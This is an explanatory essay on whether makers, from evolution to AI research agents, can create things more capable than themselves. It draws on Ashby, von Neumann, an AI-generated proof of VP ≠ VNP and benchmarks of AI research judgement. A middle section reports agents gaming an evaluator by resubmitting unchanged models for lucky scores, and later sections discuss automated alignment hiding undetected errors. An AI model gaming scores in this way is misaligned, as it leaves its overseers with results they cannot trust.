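The example shows that a selection can be larger than the instruction that prompted it, but not that the secretary is more intelligent than the employer. Looking up a name in an alphabetical list is easy however long the list is, while choosing between two plumbers may take good judgement. The extra 14.6 bits come from the directory, which other people compiled, much as the factory's extra power comes from the coal. Ashby was too quick to infer intelligence from selectivity when he wrote that a machine's selectivity, "and therefore" its intelligence,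 could exceed its designer's. A device can be very selective at one task without being intelligent, as a garden sieve is at separating stones from soil.

Still, Ashby had built a machine that found solutions he had not foreseen. The homeostat was four connected boxes, each with a needle meant to stay near the centre. When a bystander changed the settings and the needles moved away, the machine reset its own connections with values from a table of random numbers until the needles settled. The table allowed about 300,000 combinations. Ashby had specified what counted as success and a way to reject everything else, but he had not worked out which combination would succeed after a given disturbance.

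Random search would take far too long for harder problems, and Ashby spent the second half of his paper on this. His example was chess, but he counted as if every piece could move at once. With ten pieces a side and six moves for each piece, he got about 6^10 possibilities per turn and 6^40 over four turns, which would take nearly a billion billion years to search at a million a second. A player moves only one piece at a time, so there are about 60 possibilities per turn and 13 million over four turns, which would take thirteen seconds. His way of counting does apply to something like an economy, in which everything can change at once.

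The best way to shorten such a search is to settle each part of the answer separately. Imagine a lock with a thousand dials, each with a hundred settings, which makes 100^1000 combinations. If the lock gives no sign until every dial is right, trying them all at one a second would take more than 10^1992 years, and a machine a trillion times faster would hardly make a difference. If each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the search needs at most 100,000 trials, or a little more than a day. Most real problems lie somewhere between these cases. Ashby also pointed out that small changes usually have small effects, so a searcher can tell whether it is getting closer. Training a neural network depends on this, because the algorithm can calculate which way to adjust each connection without trying every combination.

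People who want a machine to solve a problem they can't solve must be able to recognise a solution, and the machine's search must be efficient enough to find one. *the legend of john henry's cerebellum*, a newsletter post that applies Ashby's paper to language models, focuses on recognising solutions. Its author considers the human brain much better at spotting mistakes than any computer, and expects AI to make little progress on problems such as managing large organisations. This view has some support, at least in research, where the best models still judge safety proposals less well than experts do. The argument is much weaker in fields where a simple program can check an answer.

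### Flat plates from rough ones

Toolmakers knew long before Ashby that they could use less precise tools to make more precise ones. Dennett mentions the straightedge, which was made with the help of an earlier straightedge, and so on back to some crude ones. Copying could have added errors at every step, yet straightedges became more accurate over time. The three-plate method, which British engineers developed by the early nineteenth century, shows how this can happen.

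A machinist starts with three roughly flat metal plates, A, B and C. She coats A with a thin layer of dye and rubs B against it, so that the dye marks B's high spots. She scrapes a little metal off those spots and repeats this until A and B touch all over. Grinding the plates together with an abrasive has a similar effect, because the high spots wear away first.

Two plates are not enough, because if A bulges upwards in the middle, B can become hollow by the same amount, and the two will fit perfectly although neither is flat. So the machinist also fits C to A, which makes C hollow too. B and C now touch only around their edges. If A bulged by 10 micrometres, the gap in the middle is 20 micrometres. The machinist scrapes down the edges of B and C until they fit each other, fits A to them again, and keeps working through the three pairs until they all fit.

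Let a, b and c be the heights of the three surfaces above a perfectly flat plane at matching points. Two plates fit when a rise in one meets an equal dip in the other, so the conditions are:

a + b = 0
a + c = 0
b + c = 0

The first two equations give b = −a and c = −a. Putting these into the third gives −2a = 0, so a, b and c are all zero, and plates that pass every test have no curvature of this kind. The tests can still miss a twist in which two opposite corners of a plate are high and the other two are low. Three plates with the same twist fit one another in their usual positions, because turning a plate face down reverses the pattern. Rotating one plate by a quarter turn spoils the fit and reveals the twist.

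The scraper isn't flat, and none of the plates was flat at the start. The added accuracy came from comparing the plates with one another. The comparisons showed where the errors were, and only flat plates could pass all of them. The machinist supplies the labour and the knowledge of the method. Similarly, the chess machine learns from the results of games what its designer couldn't tell it. The machinist can't remove errors smaller than the dye can show, and small changes of temperature also bend the plates. Going further would require a better way of detecting errors. Dennett's article includes a trace of the surface of a precision gauge block from around 1970, which magnifies its deviations a million times. With such a trace, toolmakers can directly target errors that no one could feel or see.

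### Von Neumann's threshold

The three-plate method needs a skilled machinist, but the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to know whether machines alone could produce machines more complicated than themselves. A machine tool is usually more complicated than the parts it makes, which suggests that every generation of machines should be simpler than the one before. Living things, however, reproduce without becoming simpler, and some of their descendants have become much more complex.

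In a passage from *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* quoted in Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5*, von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical size can make only lesser machines. Above that size, he wrote, the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive", and each machine could produce others that were more complex and had greater potential. In 1950, Turing similarly compared most minds to a nuclear pile below critical size, because an idea that enters them from outside soon dies away. He asked whether anyone could make a machine in which one idea would lead to many more.

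Von Neumann proved that a machine can build another machine more complicated than itself. His machine has a constructor that builds whatever a tape describes, a copier that duplicates the tape, and a controller that runs the other two in order and gives the new tape to the new machine. If the tape describes all three parts, the machine builds a complete copy of itself. The tape doesn't need to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another description and so on forever, because the machine uses the tape once as instructions and once as something to copy. If the tape also describes an extra device, F, which the machine lacks, its offspring will have F and a tape that allows them to pass it on.

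John von Neumann worked out the details of his self-reproducing machine for an imaginary grid of cells, each of which can be in one of 29 states. After he died in 1957, his colleague Arthur Burks completed the design and published it in 1966.

The existence of a definite threshold remained a conjecture. Von Neumann had no exact measure of complexity and mostly went by the number of parts. Copying alone takes very little complexity. In 1984 Christopher Langton designed a loop of 86 cells that reproduces itself but can't build anything else. Von Neumann also didn't show that the offspring would be better at anything. In his example, somebody has already designed F and put its description on the tape. Random changes to the tape could produce new designs, as mutations do, but most would break the machine, and finding the useful ones is again Ashby's problem of search.

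Foresight's essay suggests that the threshold could also be the level of ability a person needs to take part in science. Scientists don't become much cleverer during their lives, and they are probably no cleverer on average than in Galileo's day. But each good instrument or method spreads to many other scientists, so science as a whole becomes more capable. Above the threshold, most of the growth may be in the shared stock of knowledge. If so, asking whether an individual researcher, or a single AI model, can make something better than itself can be misleading, because neither works with only its own abilities.

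### Bringsjord's objection

In *Belief in the Singularity Is Logically Brittle* (2012), the logician Selmer Bringsjord gave a formal argument that no machine can create a machine in a higher class than its own. Computer scientists sort idealised machines into these classes by the problems they can solve. A finite automaton has a fixed amount of memory, so it can't check whether the brackets match in arbitrarily long expressions. A Turing machine has unlimited memory, so it can do this and can run any computer program. But Turing proved in 1936 that it can't solve the halting problem, which is to determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. A hypothetical machine called a hypercomputer could. If Bringsjord is right, a series of machines that begins with ordinary computers will never reach that higher class.

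An ordinary computer program can't write a successor that computes more than it can, because it could run the successor itself. If the successor were an ordinary program that solved the halting problem, the original could solve it too, which Turing proved impossible. The rule needs qualification when applied to makers in general. A finite automaton can print any fixed text, including a program that would work as a Turing machine if somebody supplied unlimited memory. The extra power comes from the memory, much as the secretary's extra bits came from the directory.

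The objection matters little in practice, because capability varies enormously within each class. On the same computer, sorting a million names by comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons, while a good method needs about 20 million. Deep Blue and the latest version of Stockfish also belong to the same class, yet Stockfish would easily beat Deep Blue. Bringsjord's ranking puts people at least level with every computer, because a person with enough paper and patience could carry out any program by hand. But nobody could work through one second of a modern AI chip's calculations in a lifetime.

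Bringsjord also believes that human minds can do more than any Turing machine. If he is right, computers will never match people at everything. But nobody has identified a problem that people can reliably solve and no program could, and a machine could surpass its makers at most tasks even if it fell short of them at some.

### A proof that nobody knew how to write

Mathematics provides a clear example. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof by its AI model Claude that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. OpenAI published its own AI's proof about four hours later, according to the Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026).

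The conjecture concerns two ways of getting a single number from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are:

determinant = ad − bc
permanent = ad + bc

For a larger table, both calculations take one number from each row and column, multiply them, and repeat this for every possible choice. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the other half. A table with 20 rows and 20 columns has about 2.4 × 10^18 products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that gives the determinant in a few thousand steps. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and the best known methods take roughly twice as long for each extra row.

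VP contains the families of formulas that a reasonably small number of additions and multiplications can compute, and the determinant is one of them. VNP is a larger collection that includes the permanent. "Reasonably small" means that the number of operations grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the number of rows. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the bound that Claude proved. For some positive constant c and all large n:

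operations needed for the permanent ≥ 2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

This is enough because any fixed power n^k equals 2^(k × log n). Dividing the bound's exponent by k × log n gives (c/k) × (log n)^(1/3), which grows without limit as n increases, so the permanent eventually needs more than n^k operations, however large k is. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that OpenAI's proof has a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds are well below the roughly 2^n operations that the best known methods use, so the exact difficulty of the permanent is still unknown.

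The people who built Claude did not know how to prove that VP ≠ VNP. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal research version of the model discovered the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of formal proof. Anthropic's researchers helped to improve the presentation. For many years a group of mathematicians had hoped to separate the permanent from the determinant with a programme based on algebraic geometry, but Claude's proof used almost none of it. Its ingredients were already in the mathematical literature, including a form of diagonalisation, a technique that goes back to the nineteenth century.

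In one sense, Claude's abilities come from those of earlier mathematicians. Foresight's essay predicted that everything AI thought of would be traceable to human ideas, and that people could eventually understand anything AI understood, given enough centuries. The VP ≠ VNP proof is consistent with both predictions, since people can read it. But this doesn't support the idea that a maker can't produce something more capable than itself. Claude's builders had access to the same literature, as did every other mathematician for 47 years, and none of them found the proof.

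Both companies' proofs come in a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step, which Aaronson describes as a stricter standard than journals normally demand. A person can state the theorem for Lean and trust the result without knowing how to prove anything about permanents. This is a nearly ideal form of Ashby's arrangement, but his other requirement, an efficient search, is harder to guarantee. P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science, is the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Proving VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative, doesn't settle that question, though it raised Aaronson's confidence that the answer is no from 95% to 96%. If Aaronson is right, some answers will be easy to recognise but too hard for any machine to find in general, whoever builds it.

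## Is making something more capable than oneself a sign of intelligence?

Anthropic's researchers built a model that proved a theorem none of them knew how to prove. Evolution started with much less and produced those researchers. Most people would take the model as evidence that its builders are intelligent, but few would call evolution intelligent.

### Tools for making tools

The French philosopher Henri Bergson came close to defining intelligence as the ability to make things. In *Creative Evolution* (1907), he suggested calling our species *Homo faber*, man the maker, instead of *Homo sapiens*. Cole (1996), in *creating and using*, quotes an English translation in which intelligence is "the faculty of manufacturing artificial objects, especially tools for making tools", and of varying them endlessly.

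Bergson contrasts manufactured tools with the ones that are part of animals' bodies. A mole's paws are excellent for digging, while a person with a forge can make a spade, a plough or a better forge. Bergson writes that a manufactured tool meets immediate needs less well than a natural one but can take any form and serve any purpose. Each need it satisfies also creates a new one, so its maker's range of activities keeps growing, whereas instinct keeps an animal's range fixed.

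His definition doesn't require a tool to surpass its maker. If it required only making tools that make tools, a lathe might qualify as intelligent, but it also requires endless variation, and a lathe makes something different only when a machinist sets it up differently. The definition leaves out a mathematician who works out a proof in her head and manufactures nothing, so it is more convincing as a description of what intelligent beings typically do.

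Kevin Kelly rejects the idea of a single ladder of intelligence, but in *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he writes that creating a superior mind requires "a certain threshold density of mind". A frog has some intelligence, but it could never write a program that guides a frog-like head to catch flies, and Kelly doubts that a chimpanzee could do much better. He also doubts that people are above the threshold. He says they can imagine a mind greater than their own and mistake this for being able to build one.

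Kelly found the evidence bleak when he wrote the essay. He discounted the one promising case, Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, because a brilliant move had rattled Kasparov, who was certain that a human was behind it. That part of the argument is now out of date, because Kasparov's nerves can't explain why chess engines now beat everyone and have nothing to do with the proof that VP ≠ VNP.

The frog is also weaker evidence for a threshold than it seems. A frog couldn't write even a program that plays noughts and crosses badly, so we can't learn anything specific about creating superior minds from its failure. Frogs also lack language, hands suited to fine work, and any record of earlier discoveries. Kelly himself credits the power to create minds to the human mind "collectively", which fits the suggestion in Foresight's essay that science advances more by sharing methods than by making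 scientists cleverer.

### Evolution, parents and large budgets

Evolution is the clearest counterexample to the idea that only an intelligent maker can surpass itself. As Dennett argued in defending Darwin, it produced designs without understanding any of them. Kelly agrees, describing evolution as "a very dumb process" that runs on a single yes or no, which is death. His threshold applies only to minds that create other minds. An intelligent maker may well have been quicker than evolution, which took about four billion years to produce people, but then the sign of intelligence is how fast the maker works rather than how capable its product is.

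Parents are a more familiar counterexample. Suppose genes account for half of the variation in some ability, nothing else makes relatives similar in it, and people don't choose partners based on it. In the simplest model of inheritance, about 1.6% of the children of two exactly average parents will be more than two standard deviations above average, compared with about 2.3% of all children. Average parents have such children about 70% as often as parents in general, so a brilliant child is very weak evidence of a brilliant parent.

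François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, warned in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) against confusing the process of intelligence with the artefact it produces. When researchers write a chess program, they show intelligence by analysing the problem and finding a method. The finished program is skilled at chess but may be unable to learn anything else. Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and amount of practice. He accounts for these two factors because developers can produce almost any level of skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data.

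Chollet was mainly warning against crediting a program with its makers' intelligence. People can just as easily give the makers too much credit for what the program can do. A company that trains last year's design on ten times as many chips will usually get a more capable model. Its staff may be very clever, but the improvement isn't good evidence of that, because most of it came from the extra chips.

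### Four questions about the maker

A superior product is poor evidence of its maker's intelligence unless we know how the gain came about. It helps to ask whether the maker's own choices caused the gain, which excludes luck and large budgets, and whether the maker could repeat it, which separates a method from an accident. It also matters whether the maker could do the same in new fields, because both Bergson and Chollet associate intelligence with variety instead of a single fixed skill. The last question is whether the maker could recognise success, since otherwise it has to rely on something else to separate its good products from its bad ones.

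These questions are a way to analyse examples, but they are not an established test of intelligence. The answers below are matters of judgement.

| Maker | Did its choices cause the gain? | Could it repeat the gain? | In new fields? | Could it recognise success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | No, it makes no choices | Yes | Yes, among living things | No |
| Ordinary parent of a brilliant child | Partly, through upbringing | Not reliably | Probably not | Usually |
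| Chess programmer | Yes | Yes | Often, after some study | Yes, by counting wins |
| Automated search program | Partly, among options that people define | Yes | Only if people redefine the problem | Only with a score that people supply |
| Team of AI research agents in 2026 | Yes, within a task that people set | Yes | Across similar problems so far | Much better with a test than without one |

Although evolution understands nothing, it has produced eyes many times in separate lines of animals, and wings several times. Human intelligence may be harder to repeat. *Creative Evolution* describes evolution as having many blind alleys and only one road wide enough for life to pass freely, the road through the vertebrates to humans. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, whether or not it is more capable, so a tapeworm can be as successful as a human.

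Whether raising a more capable child is a sign of a parent's intelligence depends on what the parent did. Before his children were born, the Hungarian psychologist László Polgár planned to show that early training could produce exceptional ability. He was an unremarkable chess player, but he taught the game intensively to his three daughters. Two became grandmasters, and the youngest, Judit, reached eighth place in the world. Chess also made success easy to recognise. Polgár has a much stronger claim to have caused his daughters' ability than a parent who is surprised by a gifted child. However, the sisters shared genes and a home, so they are not three independent trials, and he did not repeat the experiment in another field, such as physics.

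Kelly finds it puzzling that programmers who are not chess masters can write a program that beats one. Ashby's two-stage selection mostly explains this, since the programmers only need to choose a good way of finding moves and check whether it wins. They can also repeat the process, as Stockfish's developers do when they test proposed changes by having the old and new versions play thousands of games. The programmers can also go on to work on something else, unlike their program.

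An automated search program has less freedom. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), Barret Zoph and colleagues at Google described one that designed parts of neural networks. It proposed a design, trained a small network with it, and used the result to choose its next design. A network built from the best design beat the best human-designed one by 1.2 percentage points on a standard image-recognition test. The search program itself couldn't recognise images. Its choices contributed to the gain, but people had chosen the components it could combine and the test that scored its designs.

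Making something more capable than oneself is good evidence of intelligence when the maker chose the method, can use it again on different problems and can tell when it has worked. It is much weaker evidence without these conditions. Failing to make something more capable does not show a lack of intelligence either. Isaac Newton, for example, never produced a mind greater than his own, and nobody considers him less intelligent for that.

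### Good at making, worse at judging

A person who can design a good experiment can usually also tell which of two proposed experiments is better. AI systems in 2026 are much more uneven in these two abilities.

Chen and colleagues, whose agents trained bad habits out of other models, studied ten such habits. They included deception, flattery, inventing facts, and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each habit in parallel and could read one another's results. Between three and five public benchmarks measured the habit. On each benchmark, with 1 as a perfect score, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

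share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of the gap. The researchers combined the benchmarks using the geometric mean, which multiplies the n shares and takes the nth root. For example, shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.32 multiply to 0.064, and the cube root is 0.4. If one share is zero, the combined score is zero, so an agent can't succeed by improving one benchmark and neglecting the others. The evaluator also disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's general ability.

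For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten habits. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For all ten habits, the agents' best method also improved the model's results on an extra benchmark the agents had never seen.

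The comparison favoured the agents, which tried about 150 methods for each habit and could revise them after seeing the scores. The researchers supplied about four ideas per habit and couldn't revise any of them. A human idea that helped on four benchmarks but did nothing on the fifth scored zero. For three of the seven habits, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved general ability.

The best of 150 noisy scores is also likely to be inflated by luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and the noise followed a bell curve, the top score would typically be more than two and a half standard deviations too high. The unseen benchmark makes it unlikely that luck explains the whole improvement, but it doesn't measure how people would have done with the same number of attempts. Chen and colleagues read the result as support for a division of labour in which people build the tests, agents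 find many promising methods, and people refine them. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

The agents' choices caused much of the gain, though the agents relied heavily on earlier work. For example, 98% of their methods for reducing flattery trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, which builds on a published approach. In a single trial without the survey of earlier work, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%. Human researchers rely on earlier work too, so this hardly disqualifies the agents.

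More unusually, the agents depended on the evaluator to determine whether each method had worked. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a better score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the cheating attempts became a reported result. But an agent that resubmits the same model is plainly pursuing the score, which is useful only as long as it reflects what people want.

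*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge research before anyone has carried it out. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. At first, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The benchmark therefore includes only the 92 pairs on which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had given scores at least two points apart.

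Baig et al. estimated the 77% figure for experienced researchers by comparing the chosen answers with scores from colleagues who had not taken part in the same discussion. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%, with a margin of error of about ten points. No other model did clearly better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The benchmark has too few pairs to rank the models reliably, but they all scored below the researchers' 77%.

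Part of the weakness comes from a specific bias. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs. The models were instructed not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but they often did. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on those pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Developers can reduce this bias by deleting a paragraph, so it is probably not a deep limit on machine judgement.

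A commenter on *TASTE*'s copy on the online forum LessWrong calculated that each researcher spent only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. The commenter also noted that Fable 5 wrote very little before answering and apparently couldn't search the web. More time might change both figures. Using researchers' preferences as the correct answers is also a problem, because a model that understood the subject better than they did would lose marks for it.

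*IdeaTaste* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents anticipate the research that people later publish, provides some evidence that the gap is more than a difference of opinion. Experts compared AI proposals that did not match any later human choice with human papers that the agents had failed to anticipate. Without knowing which were which, they judged the AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed. The comparison is somewhat unequal, because the researchers behind the human papers had already shown that they could do the work.

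The results are very different when a model can run experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight fixed problems in AI research. The model designed each experiment and interpreted the outcome, while a separate program wrote the code so that coding skill would not affect the comparison. The best human expert used 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 needed to reach the same score, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37.

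So AI can make things and also has some ability to judge them. In *TasteVal*, the problem was fixed and the model could correct its expectations after each experiment. In *TASTE*, the model had to compare the promise of different projects with no results to help it. Current models are strong at judging what to try next when an experiment will soon show whether they were right. They are much weaker at deciding which problem is worth the effort, which is also something people agree about less.

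### What the singularity thesis needs

The singularity thesis needs machines that can help make better machines quickly and many times over, whether or not we call this ability intelligence. If AI agents merely search and don't really think, that is no reason to expect them to stop finding improvements. We might call a model intelligent because it writes excellent essays, but this doesn't show that it can improve AI, since, as Walsh points out, being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it.

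Of the four questions to ask about a maker, the most important here is whether it can repeat its success, because one improvement alone can't sustain growth. A process could sustain growth even if it were useless outside AI research, provided it could deal with each new obstacle within that field. People could supply the tests for a while, but progress might then depend on how fast they could write good ones.

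A maker that can't recognise success may also make things worse without anyone noticing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, considers a series of agents that each help to align the next (make it behave as people intend). Even if no agent sabotages the work, the research could look compelling but contain critical errors that both people and agents miss, so people would trust the new agent when they should not.

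This danger is greater for some kinds of improvement than for others. A timer can show that a program runs faster, and a proof checker can confirm a proof. Finding out whether a model will behave well during days of independent work may take many long trials, and some failures may be too rare or too new to have a test. Chen and colleagues expect that this could make progress on alignment slower than progress on capability, where feedback is easier to get. If so, AI could become good at building more capable successors before anyone, including the AI itself, could reliably tell whether they were safe.

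## Does a computer amplify its user the way a forklift does?

In an amplifier, a small input controls a much larger output, and the extra energy comes from another source. A singer's voice controls the sound from a loudspeaker, for example, but the electricity supply provides most of the power. When W. Ross Ashby's design for an intelligence amplifier appeared in 1956, TIME's *Intelligence Amplifier* compared the idea to a bulldozer, whose engine amplifies the muscle power of the person at the controls.

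A bulldozer moves the same amount of earth however strong its driver is. An electric bicycle that doubles every push of the pedals multiplies its rider's strength, so a stronger rider still goes faster. If computers work like the bicycle, the cleverest users will keep their lead, but if they work like the bulldozer, they will help everyone who can operate them about equally. The bicycle also stops helping when its rider stops pedaling, while a bulldozer in gear keeps pushing even if its driver isn't paying attention.

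### Licklider and Engelbart

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider hoped for a closer partnership than either of these. He compared it to the one between a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The insect's larva feeds inside the fig, and the tree can't reproduce without the insect.

In 1957 Licklider had kept a record of his own working hours. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, which meant finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. Once he spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into the same units, and then needed only a few seconds to learn what he wanted to know. If a machine removes a share p of the time a job takes, the person finishes it faster by a factor of:

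speed-up = 1 / (1 − p)

Licklider would have worked 6.7 times as fast with p at 0.85 and 100 times as fast with p at 0.99, so the gain grows as the person has less left to do.

Licklider expected people to set the goals, suggest hypotheses, judge the results and deal with rare situations, "at least in the early years". He had already seen the roles reversed in some large computer systems, where the operators mostly did what engineers had failed to automate. He suggested calling these systems "humanly extended machines". He also conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. He guessed that the partnership would have 15 productive years before then, but said it might be 10 or 500.

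Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart adopted Ashby's term in *Augmenting Human Intellect*. He argued that the whole system of a trained person, language, methods and tools becomes more intelligent, while the person's native intelligence stays the same. To show how much thinking depends on tools, he tied a pencil to a brick and wrote with it. His writing was slower and less precise, and his arm got tired. He wondered how a civilisation would have kept records or worked out long arguments if it had only ever had pencils like that.

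Engelbart also imagined a typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts. Writers could put down their thoughts in any order and rearrange them later. The better tool would thus lead to a better method, which might make other new tools worth having. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts*, he demonstrated his computer system in 1968.

Engelbart gave a special place in his scheme to the ability to choose the next step and the tool to use for it. The AI agents of 2026 do much of this themselves, so a person who sets them a task supplies a smaller part of the system's intelligence than Engelbart's typist did.

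### Barak's intelligence forklift

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who now also works on alignment at OpenAI, gave the comparison its modern form in a May 2023 post on his blog, Windows on Theory. *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* starts from a common worry. Most people agree that more computing power or a bigger brain brings more intelligence, and that more intelligence brings more power to change the world. Our ancestors also became more able to choose their own goals as they became more intelligent, and it is easy to assume that machines will too.

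Barak questions that assumption with an example about physical strength. Olga Liashchuk, a champion strongwoman, can carry a 300 kg frame for 24 metres in under 20 seconds. Barak is much weaker, but with a forklift he could lift more than she can. If strength means what someone can get done, it belongs to the driver and the forklift together. People can also pool this strength by using several forklifts on one load, or divide it among separate jobs.

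He then argues that a model trained to predict text can supply intelligence in the same way. We can write almost any problem as a text whose continuation is the answer, so a model that gets better at continuing texts gets better at solving problems in general. Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) gives an example from two sizes of GPT-3. The smaller model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 14%, and the larger one about 18%. But the smaller model subtracted three-digit numbers with 9.2% accuracy, and the larger one with 94.2%.

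A model can predict text without having goals, so Barak considers it a general problem-solver that any agent can use. If most of an agent's intelligence comes from such a model, its rivals can use the same model. He concludes that many competing powers are more likely than a single dominant one, though he warns that this might not be safer.

He also points out that the driver may be an AI. Developers can turn the model into an agent by training it further, or just by instructing it to behave like one. So his argument allows for very intelligent AI agents, but makes it less likely that any one of them would have a source of intelligence the others lack.

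The part about strength is plainly right, but we can't learn much about AI from it. The conclusion also requires that the shared part of the system have no goals of its own and that people keep sharing it.

### How much of the training is prediction?

Barak supported the first claim by noting that the "vast majority" of the computing power used on these models went into prediction. A model trained only to predict does little more than complete text. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, from the RLHF Book, gives an example from a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplied the right name and then went on to the governor of Florida. Later training teaches a model to answer the question and stop.

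That later training has grown. Notes on a lecture by the AI researcher Yann Dubois, *LLM Agents Overview* (2025), put pre-training at months of work and more than $10 million, and reinforcement learning for reasoning at weeks and more than $1 million. These minimum figures don't give an exact share, but they fit Barak's description. However, a chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 had reinforcement learning using about as much computing power as pre-training. The premise was a fair description of GPT models in 2023 but can no longer be assumed for every leading model.

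The share of computing power is also a poor guide to where the capability comes from. Kaplan objected to limits on loss because OpenAI's o3 was much more capable than GPT-4o, even though their pre-training loss was about the same. Stanford's *Guest Lecture*, notes on a talk by the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, describes planning, search and reasoning trained with reinforcement learning as increasingly central to the best models.

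This weakens Barak's argument less than one might expect. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks that somebody sets, so the same trained model can still work for a company and for its competitor. But it can also teach habits that nobody asked for. The agents that resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance were pursuing a goal other than their users', and anyone who used the same model would be exposed to the same habit. Whether a very capable system can remain a tool at all is a separate problem.

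The second claim, about sharing, depends on what companies decide to do. In Windows on Theory's *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), Barak still expects "superintelligent tools", because he thinks intelligence and obedience are independent. But he worries that a company far ahead of its rivals would keep its best models to itself and use them to train the next ones. If two companies are nearly level, the one that releases its model gains customers and money, so competition encourages sharing.

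Unlike a forklift, AI can help build better versions of itself. A firm that bought every forklift in the country would have an advantage in warehouses, but the forklifts wouldn't help it invent better ones. A company that keeps an AI research model to itself might use it to increase its lead. In March 2026, Barak wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, on Windows on Theory, that people were starting to use AI to speed up AI development. If that effect becomes strong, his original argument could fail even if every model remained willing to serve anyone.

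A forklift also lifts for whoever is driving, and Barak sees a danger in AI that is equally compliant. Government employees sometimes expose what their government is doing, as Edward Snowden did with mass surveillance. Governments would be unlikely to choose an AI that might do the same.

Barak meant the comparison to have only limited use. In his post on metaphors, written a month after the one on forklifts, he says metaphors help build intuition, but he is suspicious of any article claiming that AI will do something because it is just like something else. He recommends saying only that one aspect of AI resembles the other thing. By that standard, the forklift comparison illustrates well how a person can gain an ability without becoming more capable themselves, but it is a poor basis for predicting who will hold power.

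### Can the driver see the load?

Someone who could never lift a pallet can still see whether the forklift has lifted it. People who use AI often can't check its work so easily, because if they can't do a task themselves, they may also be unable to tell whether the machine has done it properly.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same task. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary.

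People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever partner was better (g = −0.23). If scores follow a bell curve, the second figure puts the average combined result at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's results. The combination beat both partners when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

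Two tasks from one of the experiments show how this can happen. The people and the AI had to recognise fake hotel reviews in one and classify pictures of birds in the other. Suppose the person and the AI make their mistakes independently, and are right with probabilities h and a. At least one of them is then right with probability:

1 − (1 − h) × (1 − a)

Someone who always knew which of the two to believe could reach that score.

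| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | With perfect choice between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | about 88% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | about 95% |

The AI was equally accurate in both tasks. With the birds, the AI's help closed more than half the gap between people's own score and the best possible one. With the reviews, people would have scored higher by accepting every answer the AI gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference on average.

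The AI in these experiments is now old, and most of the tasks involved choosing from a fixed set of options. On the few creative tasks, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, although the gain could have been chance. Vaccaro and colleagues also left out any task that people or the AI could not attempt alone. That excludes Barak's case, because neither a person nor a forklift can lift the load alone. The experiments are good evidence about giving people a machine's advice, but we can learn little from them about jobs that people can do only with the machine.

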